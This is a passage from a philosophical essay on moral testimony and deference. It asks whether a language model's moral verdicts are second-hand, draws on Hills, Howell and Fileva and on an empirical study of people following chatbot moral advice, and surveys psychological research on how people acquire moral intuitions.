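Huemer considers a related worry, that intuitions may be products of beliefs people already hold, and replies that intuitions often conflict with a person's moral theory. For example, philosophers who hold that the right act is always the one with the best consequences admit that it seems wrong to kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. This reply counts against the suggestion that intuitions merely follow theories, but it is less effective in the case of the grandmother, whose remark never became part of a theory and could easily stay with someone who later adopted a theory that contradicts it.

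Changing the case is a better test of whether the man's view is first-hand than asking whether it would survive her insincerity. If he learns that she was only trying to keep a will from the cousin, he may be unmoved, since he doesn't think he got the view from her. But if he says "leave it shut" when the letter holds a recipe, when it would free the prisoner, and when it names the antidote for a poisoned child, then his verdict doesn't depend on anything in those cases. More likely he will drop the view at the antidote and discover that he had never thought about it. Sidgwick recommended careful reflection and checking that one's apparent self-evident truths are consistent with each other, and both would help him. Asking his family whether they agree would not, because they were at the same table when he picked up the view.

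A harder case is a woman raised so well that she gets every variation right and can say why. Her convictions also began as things other people told her, and she too has forgotten most of the occasions. Calling her judgement second-hand for that reason would only describe her childhood. The feeling of seeing for oneself is little evidence either way, since she and the man both have it.

### The premise about other people's statements

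The testimony view rests on the premise that a verdict drawn wholly from other people's statements is testimony. If "drawn from" means where the verdict came from, the premise is not true in general, because a pupil can first accept a verdict on a teacher's word and later come to understand the reason for it.

Someone can judge by reasons they read without taking anyone's word for the conclusion. People read proofs in books, and the woman learns of the prisoner's innocence from a letter. A defender could object that the girl had buttons to consult, not just statements, while a language model trained only on text has no buttons. That would be a good objection if reasons could never come from text.

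Jones (2025), in *Could Testimony Be the Sole Source of Justification for Moral Belief?*, argues only that we should take seriously a more radical thesis, that all justification for moral beliefs ultimately comes from testimony. It is hard to see where the first speaker in the chain of testimony would have got any justification to pass on. If the thesis were true, the mature judge's verdict about the letter would also owe its justification to testimony, so the thesis would give nobody a reason to rank a model's verdicts below hers.

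Alternatively, a verdict "drawn wholly from other people's statements" could be one that rests only on what others have said is right. The premise is then true almost by definition, but it applies to a model only if the model's verdicts rest only on such statements.

Whether any model's verdicts have the three marks is an open question, and a conversation is a poor way to settle it. A chatbot told that the people who rated its answers were insincere may well reply that it would open the letter anyway, as the parrot did. It is more informative to change the prisoner's story, or to introduce something like the scanner, provided a borrowed rule couldn't cover the changes.

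## What is lost when moral views are taken on trust

Suppose the woman with the letter has an app that is nearly always right about moral questions. She types in her story, the screen shows "open it", and she opens the letter without another thought. The innocent man goes free. Many people would still feel something was wrong with how she decided, though they wouldn't mind if she had used a map to find the prison.

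In *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference* (2012), Howell sees nothing wrong with relying on Google Maps to get around New York. He then imagines an app called Google Morals, and thinks it would not be a good way to settle whether the pleasure of a steak outweighs an animal's suffering. He assumes for the sake of argument that moral questions have objectively true answers and that some people know many of them, so his unease isn't about whether the app works. McGrath had raised the problem in *The puzzle of pure moral deference* (2009), and later used it to cast doubt on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral facts.

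*Moral Testimony: Once More With Feeling* (Fletcher 2016) gives an everyday example. On your way to a boxing match, you meet a friend who tells you that the stadium is on 21st Street. You believe her and set off. Then she tells you that watching boxing is morally wrong, and you believe that too and go back to your hotel. Taking her word about boxing is strange in a way that taking her word about the street is not.

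In many apparent cases of moral deference, the person isn't deferring on the moral question. Fletcher discusses philosopher Philip Nickel's example of a man who can't decide whether to lend rent money to a friend addicted to heroin, and asks his mother. The man and his mother probably agree about what matters, so he can take "don't lend it" as a sign that she thinks the money would delay the friend's recovery. He has then learned something about the friend and reached the moral conclusion himself. As a clear case of deference, Fletcher imagines asking an acquaintance about his weekend. The acquaintance says "my cousin did something immoral" and is interrupted before he can say more. You know nothing about the cousin, yet you conclude that the cousin acted wrongly.

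Howell grades the cases by how much the adviser supplies. Relying on a scientist about whether an animal can suffer seems fine to him, even if a moral conclusion follows. It is more troubling to ask a priest whether to lie when your parents ask if they were good parents, even if you already believe in honesty and in honouring your parents and the priest only weighs the two for you. It is worst to learn from the priest what has value. On this scale the woman's use of the app is fairly mild, since she cares about both the promise and the prisoner and only wants to know which should prevail. It would be much worse if she had to look up whether an innocent man's imprisonment matters.

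### Knowledge that one may not use

Howell rejects two arguments that moral deference seems bad because nobody can learn moral truths from another's word. One is that people can't tell who the experts are, but a person could check an adviser on questions she can answer herself, and then rely on him about others. The other is that people disagree too much about morality. Yet almost everyone agrees that it is wrong to torture people for fun, and deferring about that seems, if anything, worse than deferring about a disputed question. Howell also imagines an amnesiac who discovers that he used to believe that his wife's name was Lanie and that abortion is wrong. The man should probably accept the name, but there seems to be something wrong with simply readopting the view of abortion, though he has no reason to suspect his former self of lying.

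McShane (2019), in *Against epistemic pessimism about moral testimony*, defends the No Difference Thesis, which holds that moral testimony passes warrant from speaker to hearer in the same way as testimony about anything else. Warrant is, roughly, the support a belief needs to count as knowledge. McShane argues that all the major theories of testimony support the thesis.

Someone can accept that thesis and still think there is something wrong with moral deference, a view philosophers call pessimism. Robert Hopkins thinks that testimony may make moral knowledge available, but that a further norm forbids people to use it. On his account, morality requires us to grasp for ourselves the reasons behind our moral views. Norms like this exist outside ethics. Fileva (2022), in *Moral Testimony and Collective Moral Governance*, points out that a referee shouldn't simply adopt a second referee's verdict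 on a manuscript. Even if the second referee is the better judge and the verdict is good evidence, the editor asked the first referee for her own.

### Hills's six abilities

Hopkins's norm depends on what it means to grasp the reasons, and Hills has the most developed account of this. She holds that a person who understands why a moral claim is true believes the claim and its correct explanation, and has six abilities. In the woman's case, the claim is that she ought to open the letter. The explanation is roughly that opening it is the only way to free an innocent man, and that this outweighs her promise.

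1. She can follow the explanation when someone else gives it.
2. She can give it in her own words, for instance to a brother who accuses her of betraying their mother.
3. From what she promised and what the letter would do for the prisoner, she can conclude that she ought to open it.
4. She can draw the right conclusion in a similar case. If she had promised never to speak to a certain uncle, and only his evidence could free the man, she would conclude that she ought to speak to him.
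5. If someone tells her only that she ought to open the letter, she can find the right explanation. A person without this ability might suppose that promises to the dead don't count.
6. If someone tells her only that she ought to speak to the uncle, she can explain that too.

The app gives the woman only the claim. If she has the fifth ability, she can work out the explanation herself from there. Otherwise she will have to consult the app again about the uncle.

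Hills argues that these abilities matter because they let a person judge correctly in other circumstances and because they affect the moral worth of what she does. Kant compared two shopkeepers who give the right change, one out of duty and one out of self-interest, and held that only the dutiful one's action had moral worth. Hills considers a shopkeeper who gives the right change only because somebody told him it was right. He may mean well, but the reasons that make his action right play no part in his choice, so she thinks it lacks moral worth.

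Howell thinks this conclusion is hasty. Suppose Sally and Bobby both learn from their priest that lying is wrong. Bobby then tells the truth because the priest said so, while Sally tells it because lying is wrong, which she knows from the priest. Howell thinks Sally's position is the more natural one and that she acts for the right reason. Hills could answer that the wrongness of lying isn't what makes it wrong. If Sally knows nothing about what a lie does to the person who believes it, she still doesn't know why lying is wrong, though she is better off than Bobby.

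### Character, autonomy and feeling

Howell agrees that understanding matters but denies that it is all that matters. He imagines Urkel, who has studied ethics deeply but has no moral intuitions. Urkel asks Google Morals whether it is bad to cause pain unnecessarily, and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a race riot. From the answers he can work out and explain everything else. Howell counts him as having understanding, but something is seriously wrong with him. Howell also imagines Ursula, who is bad at following sophisticated explanations and defers to others when stating her reasons. Yet she reliably does the right thing, feels as she should and gives good advice. Howell finds her admirable, which seems right.

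He concludes that deference is a problem of character. A generous person believes that she should give, wants to give and feels good about it, and these dispositions strengthen one another. A belief taken from the app comes without the other dispositions. A psychopath could learn from it that suffering is bad and remain indifferent to suffering. Needing to be told that suffering is bad, unlike needing directions to Boston, also reflects on a person's character, because he probably lacks the feelings that would have shown him. In *Moral testimony pessimism*, Crisp (2014) likewise holds that relying on another's moral word is inconsistent with true practical wisdom, and so bad in one respect, though other considerations may outweigh this.

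Hills doubts that only moral beliefs taken on trust can fail to be integrated with the rest of a person's character. Someone might "just see" that stem cell research is permissible without connecting it to anything else he believes, or just see that he should help the needy and not care very much. And someone who accepts a true moral belief on trust may integrate it later.

Julia Driver's explanation, as Fileva summarises it, is that moral deference undermines autonomy. Howell sees no action that the deferring person performs unfreely. The woman chooses to consult the app, and once she has its answer she is free to open the letter or not. She depends on the app, but if depending on something outside oneself destroyed autonomy, nobody would be autonomous.

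Fletcher instead bases his explanation on feeling. Fileva groups his view with a proposal in Enoch (2014), *A Defense Of Moral Deference*, that people expect a moral judgement to be an emotional achievement as well as an intellectual one. They want someone who condemns an act to be moved by whatever makes it wrong. If all you know is that the cousin did something immoral, there is nothing in particular for you to be angry or sad about. Fletcher thinks his explanation also covers deference about art and about what is good for oneself. Howell gives the example of a person who believes on a friend's word that Verdi's *Aida* is a great work, though it doesn't move him. Fileva objects that someone may have good reasons for judging a distant calamity morally terrible without being distraught, and people don't think he formed his judgement improperly.

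### The case for deferring

Philosophers who think moral deference is often acceptable are called optimists. According to Hills, the optimist Paulina Sliwa argues that the unease about deference comes from other features of the examples that provoke it. In some, the person is ignorant of something basic. In Sliwa's example, Sam sees a child drowning in a lake and can't decide whether to ruin his new suit. He phones a reliable friend, who tells him to save the child, and he does. Sam's ignorance is alarming, but given that ignorance, he did well to phone. Other examples concern disputed questions such as eating meat, and relying on someone's word about any disputed question is a bad idea. In others, the person asking seems to want to avoid responsibility. Sliwa thinks nothing is wrong with moral deference when these factors are absent.

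An example from the philosopher Karen Jones, which Hills quotes, fits that description. Peter is committed to opposing sexism but is bad at recognising it unless it is flagrant. Some women tell him that certain men are sexist, but he can't see why. Jones thinks he should take their word for it. Most people would probably agree, and few would think worse of him for doing so than for insisting on working it out himself.

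Enoch argues that when the stakes are high, as in judging whether a war is just, getting the answer right can matter more than the reasons against deference. *Moral Reasons for Moral Beliefs* (Reisner and Van Weelden 2015) makes the same point with a case in which Gillian is shipwrecked on an island whose inhabitants are at war, and has to decide quickly whether to shoot a man who may mean her no harm. She can carry a device that shows her what a moral expert believes, or take a pill that speeds up her own reasoning. By stipulation, the expert is more likely to be right. Reisner and Van Weelden find it puzzling that anyone would advise her to take the pill, since she could end up shooting a harmless man for the sake of judging for herself.

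The letter also involves high stakes. If the woman is unsure and the app is reliable, she should use it, and most pessimists could agree. Hills says some people would do better to find someone who can tell them what to do. Howell thinks one should almost always defer when finding the answer another way would have substantial downsides. This leaves pessimists with the claim that something is lost even when deferring is the right choice.

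Fileva calls moral deference "guilty until proven innocent". People need a reason for it in each case, whereas convenience is reason enough to let a friend calculate the tip. She argues that the standard explanations of this presumption against deference fail. People trust their own intuitions about runaway trolleys without being able to say what distinguishes one case from another, and few philosophers object, so the trouble with deference can't just be that understanding is missing. It can't just be that feeling is missing either. People object to relying on somebody else's understanding or feeling. She traces the objection to the part individuals play in a set of shared practices she calls collective moral governance, not to a defect in any one believer.

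*Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* proposes a simpler explanation, that moral deference looks suspicious because deferring to someone no better placed to judge than oneself is suspicious on any subject. That may well explain the boxing case, but it is less helpful with Google Morals, which is stipulated to be better placed than its users.

Boyd's *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* questions the assumption that accepting testimony always means deferring. Boyd calls testimony cooperative when the hearer's own background beliefs play a significant part in what she comes to believe, and argues that it can then be a source of understanding and not merely its cause. For example, a friend might tell the woman to open the letter and think of what the prisoner is losing, and she might combine this with what she already knows about prison. Fileva would reply that if the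 woman now understands the reasons, her belief no longer rests on the friend's word. Their disagreement is partly about words, but Boyd's category is useful for thinking about chatbots, which usually give reasons along with their verdicts.

### A model and its text, a user and a model

When the woman consults a chatbot, she may be deferring to the model on moral questions, and the model may be deferring to the people whose writing it learned from. An objection to one kind of deference isn't automatically an objection to the other.

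Howell's complaint about character is that deference bypasses the feelings and motives from which a moral belief ought to come. This may not apply to a language model, because it isn't clear that a model has such feelings or motives. If it doesn't, learning from text didn't deprive it of them. Driver's complaint has a similar difficulty, since it assumes the model had autonomy it could have exercised. Fileva's explanation concerns members of a moral community, and it is doubtful whether a chatbot is one.

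Missing understanding is different, because Hills defines understanding largely by abilities, which a system can have or lack whether or not it feels anything. If a model advises the woman to open the letter but, in the case of the uncle, advises her to keep silent and let the man stay in prison, it has no more understanding than someone who got the first answer from the app. As with the scanner, changing the case is a better test of a model than asking for its reasons.

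If the weak version of the testimony view is right, a capable model is a lot like Urkel, who can extend and explain his moral views but took their starting points on trust. Howell admits that Urkel in some sense doesn't understand his basic judgements, but adds that it isn't clear that people who rely on intuitions are any better off. If they aren't, Urkel mainly lacks feeling and motivation, which it makes least sense to demand of a model.

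The user is a person with a character to develop, so all the pessimists' complaints can apply to her. She is also worse off than Howell's user in one way, because nobody has shown that chatbots are reliable about morality. She could check the model on moral questions she is sure about, as Howell suggests, but this would give her only modest evidence about a hard case like hers.

### Whether people follow the advice or the reasons

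Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, tested how a chatbot's moral advice affects people's judgements. In the first of three studies, 189 people in Britain read six everyday dilemmas, such as whether to honour an agreement to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 after finding that it would fetch $300 online. GPT-4o had written four sentences of advice for each side of every dilemma, and each participant saw either only selfish advice or only altruistic advice. The researchers told some participants that ChatGPT had written the advice and others that a philosopher with a PhD had. Participants then rated what should be done from −50 (selfish) to 50 (altruistic). Those who saw selfish advice answered about 13 points lower than those who saw altruistic advice. The supposed author made no detectable difference to their answers, although participants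 rated the philosopher as more reliable.

The second study, with 490 people, gave the adviser a track record. Participants answered a dilemma, then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to give some of them useless advice. For example, it told one participant with lazy teammates to hold daily interpretive dance sessions and acquire three kinds of potted plant. On a scale from −50 to 50, participants rated the useless version −33 on average and the sensible version 38. AdviceAI then showed everyone advice on the original dilemma, using text GPT-4o had written for the first study. Answers shifted with the advice, by 18.5 points on average, counting changes in either direction. Again, the researchers found no sign that the adviser's track record affected how far people moved.

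People who disregard an adviser's reputation might be attending to its reasons, which would be good news. The third study, with 663 people, tested this. Everyone received selfish advice from a sensible AdviceAI, accompanied by the original reasons, a neutral restatement of the dilemma, or absurd reasons, such as that laptops become sentient and might feel underappreciated if sold for only $200. The advice without reasons moved answers about 7 points towards the selfish option, and the advice with absurd reasons moved them about 7 points the other way. The original reasons were not significantly more persuasive than none.

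Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to the model one piece of advice at a time, as long as the advice seems good enough. They are cautious about their finding that absurd reasons backfired, which they had not predicted. They also cite a 2026 study by Krügel and colleagues, in which participants saw a dilemma about sacrificing someone and a supposed screenshot of ChatGPT's answer. Adding a short justification to that answer didn't make it more persuasive either.

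The results show that people can be moved without good reasons, but this is weaker evidence of deference in the philosophers' sense. Across the groups given good reasons and no reasons, the average answer fell from 25.3 to 16.9. That implies a fall of about 10 points with good reasons and 7 without, and the study could have missed a real difference of that size. The supposedly bare recommendation also included the main reason for selling the laptop online, since it advised participants to sell it "for more money" and then repeated the two prices. Someone already torn between the uncle and the extra $100 might have taken this as a nudge to give the money more weight. In Howell's terms that would be one of the milder kinds of deference, and in Fletcher's it might be only indirect reliance. The stakes were also low, and people might think harder about a prisoner than about a laptop.

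Most participants said that the advice hadn't affected their answers, and they rejected the idea that the model's recommendation was in itself a reason to change them. Those who saw good reasons reported more rethinking than those who saw none, but their answers hadn't moved significantly further. People may therefore not be able to tell whether they are deferring to a chatbot.

How much the testimony view matters to users depends partly on whether they weigh a model's reasons or rely on its verdict. Landes and colleagues point out that a good reason is still good when a liar gives it, so someone who weighs the model's reasons for herself needn't care what its verdict rests on. If the chatbot's answer made the woman think about the prisoner, and she opens the letter because of that, it doesn't matter much whether the model understands anything about prisoners. But if she opens it because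 the chatbot recommended it, she is relying on the model's verdict and therefore on its basis.

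## How people acquire their moral intuitions

The mature judge who opens the letter believed that promises bind and that prison is terrible for an innocent man long before she examined those beliefs. Psychologists disagree about how she acquired them. Some think she inherited part of their content. Others think she inherited only an ability to learn her neighbours' rules, or nothing specific to morality.

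People can learn about morality without being taught. For example, a small boy who hits his sister and sees her cry learns something about hitting. Heyes (2024), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, distinguishes what children inherit genetically, what they learn by their own efforts and what they learn from other people. Only the last resembles testimony, and even then the lesson need not be stated, since adults also "leak" their attitudes through emotional reactions and casual remarks.

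### An inborn moral grammar

In *Universal moral grammar* (2007), John Mikhail models moral judgement on Noam Chomsky's account of language. Chomsky argued that children come to know more about grammar than the speech around them could have taught them, so some of that knowledge must be inborn. Mikhail thinks the same is true of their knowledge of right and wrong.

Mikhail relies heavily on trolley cases. In Switch, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a side track, where it will kill one. In Footbridge, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. People are more willing to divert the trolley than to push the man, although one person dies either way. Mikhail explains this by two legal rules that he thinks people apply unconsciously. One prohibits intentional battery, which is roughly harmful contact brought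 about on purpose. The other is the principle of double effect, which sometimes permits harming a person as a foreseen side effect of doing good, but not as the means of doing it. The large man's body is the means of stopping the trolley, whereas the death of the person on the side track is a side effect, because the five would be just as safe if that person jumped clear.

People could have such rules in their heads without having been born with them. Mikhail's case that the rules may be inborn is an argument from the poverty of the stimulus, which he defends against the philosopher Chandra Sripada in *The Poverty of the Moral Stimulus* (2008). According to Mikhail, Sripada assumes that children only have to learn simple commands such as "don't hit other children". Mikhail replies that even young children have something closer to a legal code, with abstract ideas of crime, contract and agency.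 He thinks that neither explicit instruction nor any known process of imitation or socialisation could have given them this.

If he is right, the judge's sense that her promise binds her comes less from what other people have told her than it seems to. But the argument depends on which learning processes psychologists know about, and the discovery of a new one could undo it. Mikhail himself calls the evidence for his theory inconclusive and claims "at least modest support" from it.

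### An inborn talent for local rules

Sripada and Stich, in *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (2012, first published in 2006), give more weight to differences between societies. Every society they know of has norms, and most have some rule against killing, assault and incest, but the details vary enormously. The Semai of the Malaysian rain forest forbid hitting and even insults, while the Yanomamö of South America allow men to settle conflicts by violence and admire a show of fighting spirit. Egyptians in the Roman period openly practised marriage between brothers and sisters. Sripada and Stich also warn against counting "murder is wrong" as a universal norm, since "murder" roughly means impermissible killing.

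They propose that people are born with mechanisms for acquiring norms, and leave open how much of the norms' content is also inborn. One mechanism detects that a norm is in force and infers what it requires. Stich, in a later summary, says that it picks out norms whose violation people typically punish. A second mechanism stores the rules and produces a desire to obey them and to punish those who don't. On this account, the judge could have learned from her family that promises must be kept, while the force with which she feels this comes from her biology.

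Their best evidence for that force is a 2002 experiment by Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter. They put 240 people into groups of four and gave each person 20 units of money to keep or invest. Each unit invested paid 0.4 units to every member of the group. If all four invested everything, each ended up with 32 units, but someone who kept all 20 while the others invested everything got 44. In one version, players could then pay one unit to take three away from someone else in the group. The groups changed after every round and nobody knew who the others were, so players who punished a free-rider couldn't expect to benefit if he invested more later. Even so, 84.3% punished someone at least once in six rounds.

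Heyes agrees that people sometimes want to punish for its own sake, but doubts that this requires an inborn mechanism specialised for norms, since rats, mice and hamsters will also work for the chance to fight. She adds that outside the laboratory people seldom accept a loss to punish a wrong done to somebody else when no one is watching, whereas in an economic game the experimenter is always watching. Even if the game shows that people want to punish, it can't show how the players came to think that everyone should contribute.

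### Working out a rule from a few examples

The philosopher Shaun Nichols and his collaborators dispute Mikhail's premise that no known kind of learning is powerful enough to explain how people acquire moral intuitions. *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (Nichols, Kumar and colleagues, 2016) proposes that children learn moral rules by ordinary statistical inference, using the size principle. Under this principle, if two rules both fit everything a child has seen, the one that covers fewer cases is more probable.

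Suppose a father has scolded his daughter three times for opening the garden gate. She might conclude that she mustn't open it, or that she mustn't let it stand open, whoever opened it. Under the broader rule, he would sometimes have scolded her for walking past a gate that her brother had opened. If half of all breaches were of that kind, the chance that three in a row would all be openings would be ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. Under the narrower rule, all three would be openings. If she first thought the two rules equally likely, she should now favour the narrower one by eight to one. Although her father never mentioned it, she has drawn the distinction between doing something and allowing it, which nativists like Mikhail credit to an inborn grammar.

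People draw the same conclusion from even less evidence. *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017) discusses an earlier finding that participants needed only one example of a person intentionally causing an outcome to infer that the rule forbade causing it but not allowing it to happen. In the gate example, one scolding would give odds of only two to one. Ayars and Nichols suggest that experience explains the stronger inference, though an inborn bias could too. Most rules people have learned forbid doing things, so they expect the next rule to do the same. Similarly, someone who has opened ten bags of marbles and found that each held only one colour will guess the colour of a whole new bag from one marble.

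Nichols's *Rational rules* has since extended this approach to the assumption that whatever isn't forbidden is allowed. Partington, Nichols and Kushnir apply it to rules that bind only members of one's own group, and argue that no deep-rooted tribal bias is needed to explain why people learn them so readily.

This work weakens the argument from poverty of the stimulus by identifying a process that could derive subtle distinctions from little evidence, but it doesn't establish that children learn that way. As Heyes notes, the account also assumes that children inherit rich resources, including the concepts of agent, intention and cause. A nativist can add that a rule about gates is a small part of what children master, and that a theory of learning has to explain it together with their understanding of self-defence, honest mistakes, provocation and the duty to rescue.

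The girl's rule is also hard to classify as taught or untaught. Her father's disapproval is close to testimony about three particular acts, but she inferred the general rule herself and could apply it to a gate he has never seen.

### Learning to think in rules at all

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* defines norm psychology as the mechanisms by which people learn, obey and enforce norms. Heyes argues that people learn much of this psychology, as well as the norms themselves. In her view, small children comply with norms through general-purpose processes that other animals share. A child gives away a toy and gets a hug, so she gives again. She finds familiar behaviour pleasant to watch and unfamiliar behaviour unsettling, which is enough to make her friendly to people who conform and unfriendly to others. Later, by talking with adults and other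 children, she learns to think explicitly about what is required and forbidden. Heyes calls such a socially acquired mental skill a cognitive gadget. On her account, children also learn emotions such as guilt and righteous indignation from others.

She imagines a Victorian child who stands whenever an adult enters the room. At first he does it for the smiles, but in time he comes to enjoy the act itself and no longer needs them. He might sincerely report that staying seated just seems wrong, as the man who had forgotten his grandmother's remarks did about opening letters.

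Heyes proposes that a trait counts as inborn only if a child's surroundings contain too little information for the child to have learned it. A universal trait may still be learned, since societies facing similar problems of cooperation could arrive at similar solutions. So may an important one, since reading matters greatly in many societies and humans did not evolve a special mechanism for it. A trait that develops early may also be learned if adults supply plenty of hints. For example, Western parents reading picture books with their children refer to fairness more often when explaining why members of their own group deserve help than when the characters are outsiders.

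Heyes's main evidence against a dedicated mechanism for norms is that people confuse what is common with what is right. Researchers told children aged 4 to 13 that a group usually listened to one kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to another kind, and some explained that it wasn't allowed. Among adults in 30 European countries, those who thought that casual sex or paying cash to avoid tax was more frequent also tended to find it more justifiable. Heyes accepts that these results don't rule out an inborn mechanism that works badly. In daily life, what most people do is also some evidence of what they approve of. Heyes presents her theory as a rival for others to test, not as proven. Westra and Andrews (2023) are broadly sympathetic but suspect that an even wider range of processes is involved.

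If people absorb standards from what is common, some of their moral convictions don't come from testimony in the strict sense. The children could have come to think other music was wrong without anyone telling them so. But a conviction acquired this way is no more based on reasons than one acquired from testimony.

### How far verdicts differ between societies

For a long time, psychologists drew conclusions about all humans from studies of people who were Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. In 2010, Henrich and colleagues coined the acronym WEIRD for these people and warned that they are a poor guide to everyone else. A response that seems natural to every student in an American laboratory may be common to all humans or only to Americans.

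Awad, Dsouza and colleagues' *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (2020) is the largest test of trolley judgements more widely. About 70,000 visitors to a website judged Switch, Footbridge and a third case, Loop. In Loop, the side track curves back towards the five, so diverting the trolley saves them only because it hits the one worker and stops. On average across countries, 81% chose to sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge, and the order was the same in all 42 countries.

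Awad and colleagues think that such a uniform order is better explained by basic cognitive processes than by cultural norms. *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* objects that they give no evidence for this. If rules in most societies forbid causing harm more often than allowing it, people everywhere might learn much the same order from their own experience. The participants were also more alike than their countries are. Of the about 20,000 who answered a survey, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had been to college. The figures don't fit double effect neatly. The worker in Loop is a means of stopping the trolley, like the man in Footbridge, yet people judged Loop much more like Switch. Awad and colleagues note that many people find it hard to decide whether the worker's death is intended, and that only Footbridge requires personal force.

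The level of acceptance, unlike the order, varied a good deal between countries. It was higher in countries with more relational mobility, where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones. Across the 23 countries with data, the correlation was 0.67 for Switch and 0.64 for Footbridge. People who endorse sacrifice strike others as less trustworthy, and Awad and colleagues suggest that this matters more where a lost friend is hard to replace. That pressure might change what people think or only what they are willing to say, and the data don't show which. *Small-scale utilitarianism* reports high acceptance of sacrifice among horticulturalists in Nicaragua, which is a little surprising if people in small, close-knit communities have few chances to find new partners.

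Earlier research that Awad and colleagues cite found that approval in cases like Footbridge rose steadily over a few decades, reaching about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. Genes don't change that quickly, so something in people's surroundings must have affected how wrong it seems to push a man off a bridge.

Societies also differ over how much a wrongdoer's intentions matter. Most people think it worse to harm somebody on purpose than by accident. Barrett and colleagues (2016) concluded from a study of small-scale societies that the role of intentions varies fundamentally. Awad and colleagues, summarising that study and a later one, write that some such societies do not distinguish between deliberate and accidental harm. If so, a moral principle that seems basic to a Western lawyer may be partly a local custom. But *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than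 others?* points out that people everywhere judge by outcomes alone in some contexts, so the difference may lie in how widely they do so.

Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, show how misleading an apparent moral difference between cultures can be. In Madagascar, people appear to ignore intention when they respond to incest. They expect catastrophe even if the couple didn't know they were related. Innocent people suffer, and the whole community has to repair the damage. Yet Malagasy people understand the role of intention, both in other wrongs and in incest. Astuti and Bloch conclude that they are considering both who is to blame and a more troubling question about what society itself would be like. An outsider who recorded only the response to incest would have concluded that the Malagasy don't care about intentions.

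People can therefore reach different verdicts from the same principles if they hold different beliefs about facts. Two villages might both think it wrong to cause great suffering, but the people of one believe that the dead are tormented when the living break promises to them, and the people of the other believe that the dead feel nothing. They may well disagree about the woman's letter without disagreeing about any moral principle. Villagers learn the belief about the dead from each other, so the difference would still be taught, but the elders would have taught a factual belief rather than a moral principle.

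This explanation has limits. Visitors to Awad and colleagues' website all read the same description of the trolley, translated into ten languages, but their judgements still differed by country. Some may have doubted that one man could stop the trolley, but it would be odd if that doubt varied with relational mobility. Some of the variation probably comes from how much weight people give to the same facts.

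### What children have before anyone explains

If babies make moral judgements, they could hardly have learned them from what people say. In a 2011 experiment by Kiley Hamlin and Karen Wynn, nine-month-olds watched a puppet try to open a box with a toy inside. A second puppet helped it and a third hindered it. When encouraged to reach for either the helper or the hinderer, 75% of the babies chose the helper.

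Other researchers have had trouble repeating results like this. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, failed twice, with different teams of experimenters. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated a 2007 study using animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin. Of 32 infants, 16 reached for the helper, as expected by chance, although with so few infants the study could easily have missed a real preference of 60%. Lucca and colleagues then ran a replication across many laboratories and also failed to find the preference.

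The question isn't quite settled. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* reports that babies looked more at the helper in a scene with a ball, and suggests that looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, which reviews ten years of joint projects by the ManyBabies consortium, warns that current methods have limitations that larger samples alone can't fix. For now, the helper studies are weak support for an inborn moral sense, and even a reliable preference for helpers wouldn't be enough to establish one. Heyes cites computer models that reproduce the preference with simple associative learning, and a nine-month-old has had plenty of experience of being fed and picked up. Preferring the helpful puppet is also very different from thinking that the other one did wrong.

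Older children give better evidence. The psychologist Elliot Turiel found that they treat harm as wrong whatever the authorities say. A child will typically say that talking out of turn is fine if the teacher allows it, but that hitting is wrong even with permission. Sripada and Stich report that between the ages of three and five, children can tell rules like the one against hitting from other social rules.

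Turiel's finding is better evidence about the basis of a child's judgement than about its origin. A girl who thinks hitting would be wrong even with the teacher's permission isn't simply deferring to the teacher, but she may still have learned from her parents that permission doesn't excuse hitting. The finding therefore counts against the idea that children only repeat the rules of whoever is in charge, though it can't establish how much she was taught.

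Cross-cultural work complicates this picture. Richard Shweder and colleagues compared children and adults in Hyde Park, Illinois, with those in Bhubaneswar, India, and found many differences between the two communities' moral norms, most of them present by age seven. Henrich and colleagues studied 15 small-scale societies and found that much of the variation in how adults shared and cooperated in economic games was already present by age nine. Children plainly acquire many local norms early. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that adults condemned wrongs less severely when they had happened long ago or far away, or when a local authority accepted them. This challenges Turiel's view, though people may still consider an act wrong when a local authority's approval makes it seem less bad. The researchers had predicted the pattern on evolutionary grounds,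 so even people's readiness to follow local authority might be partly inherited.

In experiments by Ayars and Nichols, in *Rational learners and metaethics*, adults used the degree of consensus about a moral claim to infer whether it was true for everyone or only relative to a group. They argue that this is reasonable, since consensus can be evidence either way. Someone who is certain that cruelty is wrong everywhere, and feels that she just sees it, may be relying partly on never having met anyone who disagreed.

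## The reply that human intuitions are second-hand too

If a chatbot's advice about the letter is second-hand because the chatbot learned morality from people, a human adviser's advice seems second-hand too, because the adviser learned morality from parents, neighbours and books. This is the parity reply. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) gave a similar reply to the complaint that a machine can never do anything really new. He wrote that nobody can be certain that his own original work wasn't just "the growth of the seed planted in him by teaching".

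In premises, the reply runs as follows.

1. People acquire most of the convictions they call moral intuitions from other people.
2. Some of the convictions they acquire in this way are nevertheless first-hand judgements.
3. So acquiring a verdict from other people does not by itself make it second-hand.

The reply needs a conviction that someone learned from others and now holds first-hand. Saying that some human intuitions are first-hand would not be enough, because an opponent could answer that those are exactly the few that nobody taught. The girl with the buttons is an example from arithmetic. A moral example is the woman whose parents raised her so well that she gets every variation right and can say why. One case is enough, since the conclusion only denies that everything learned from others is second-hand. So it matters less than one might think how much of morality people inherit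 and how much they learn.

### McGrath on inherited moral knowledge

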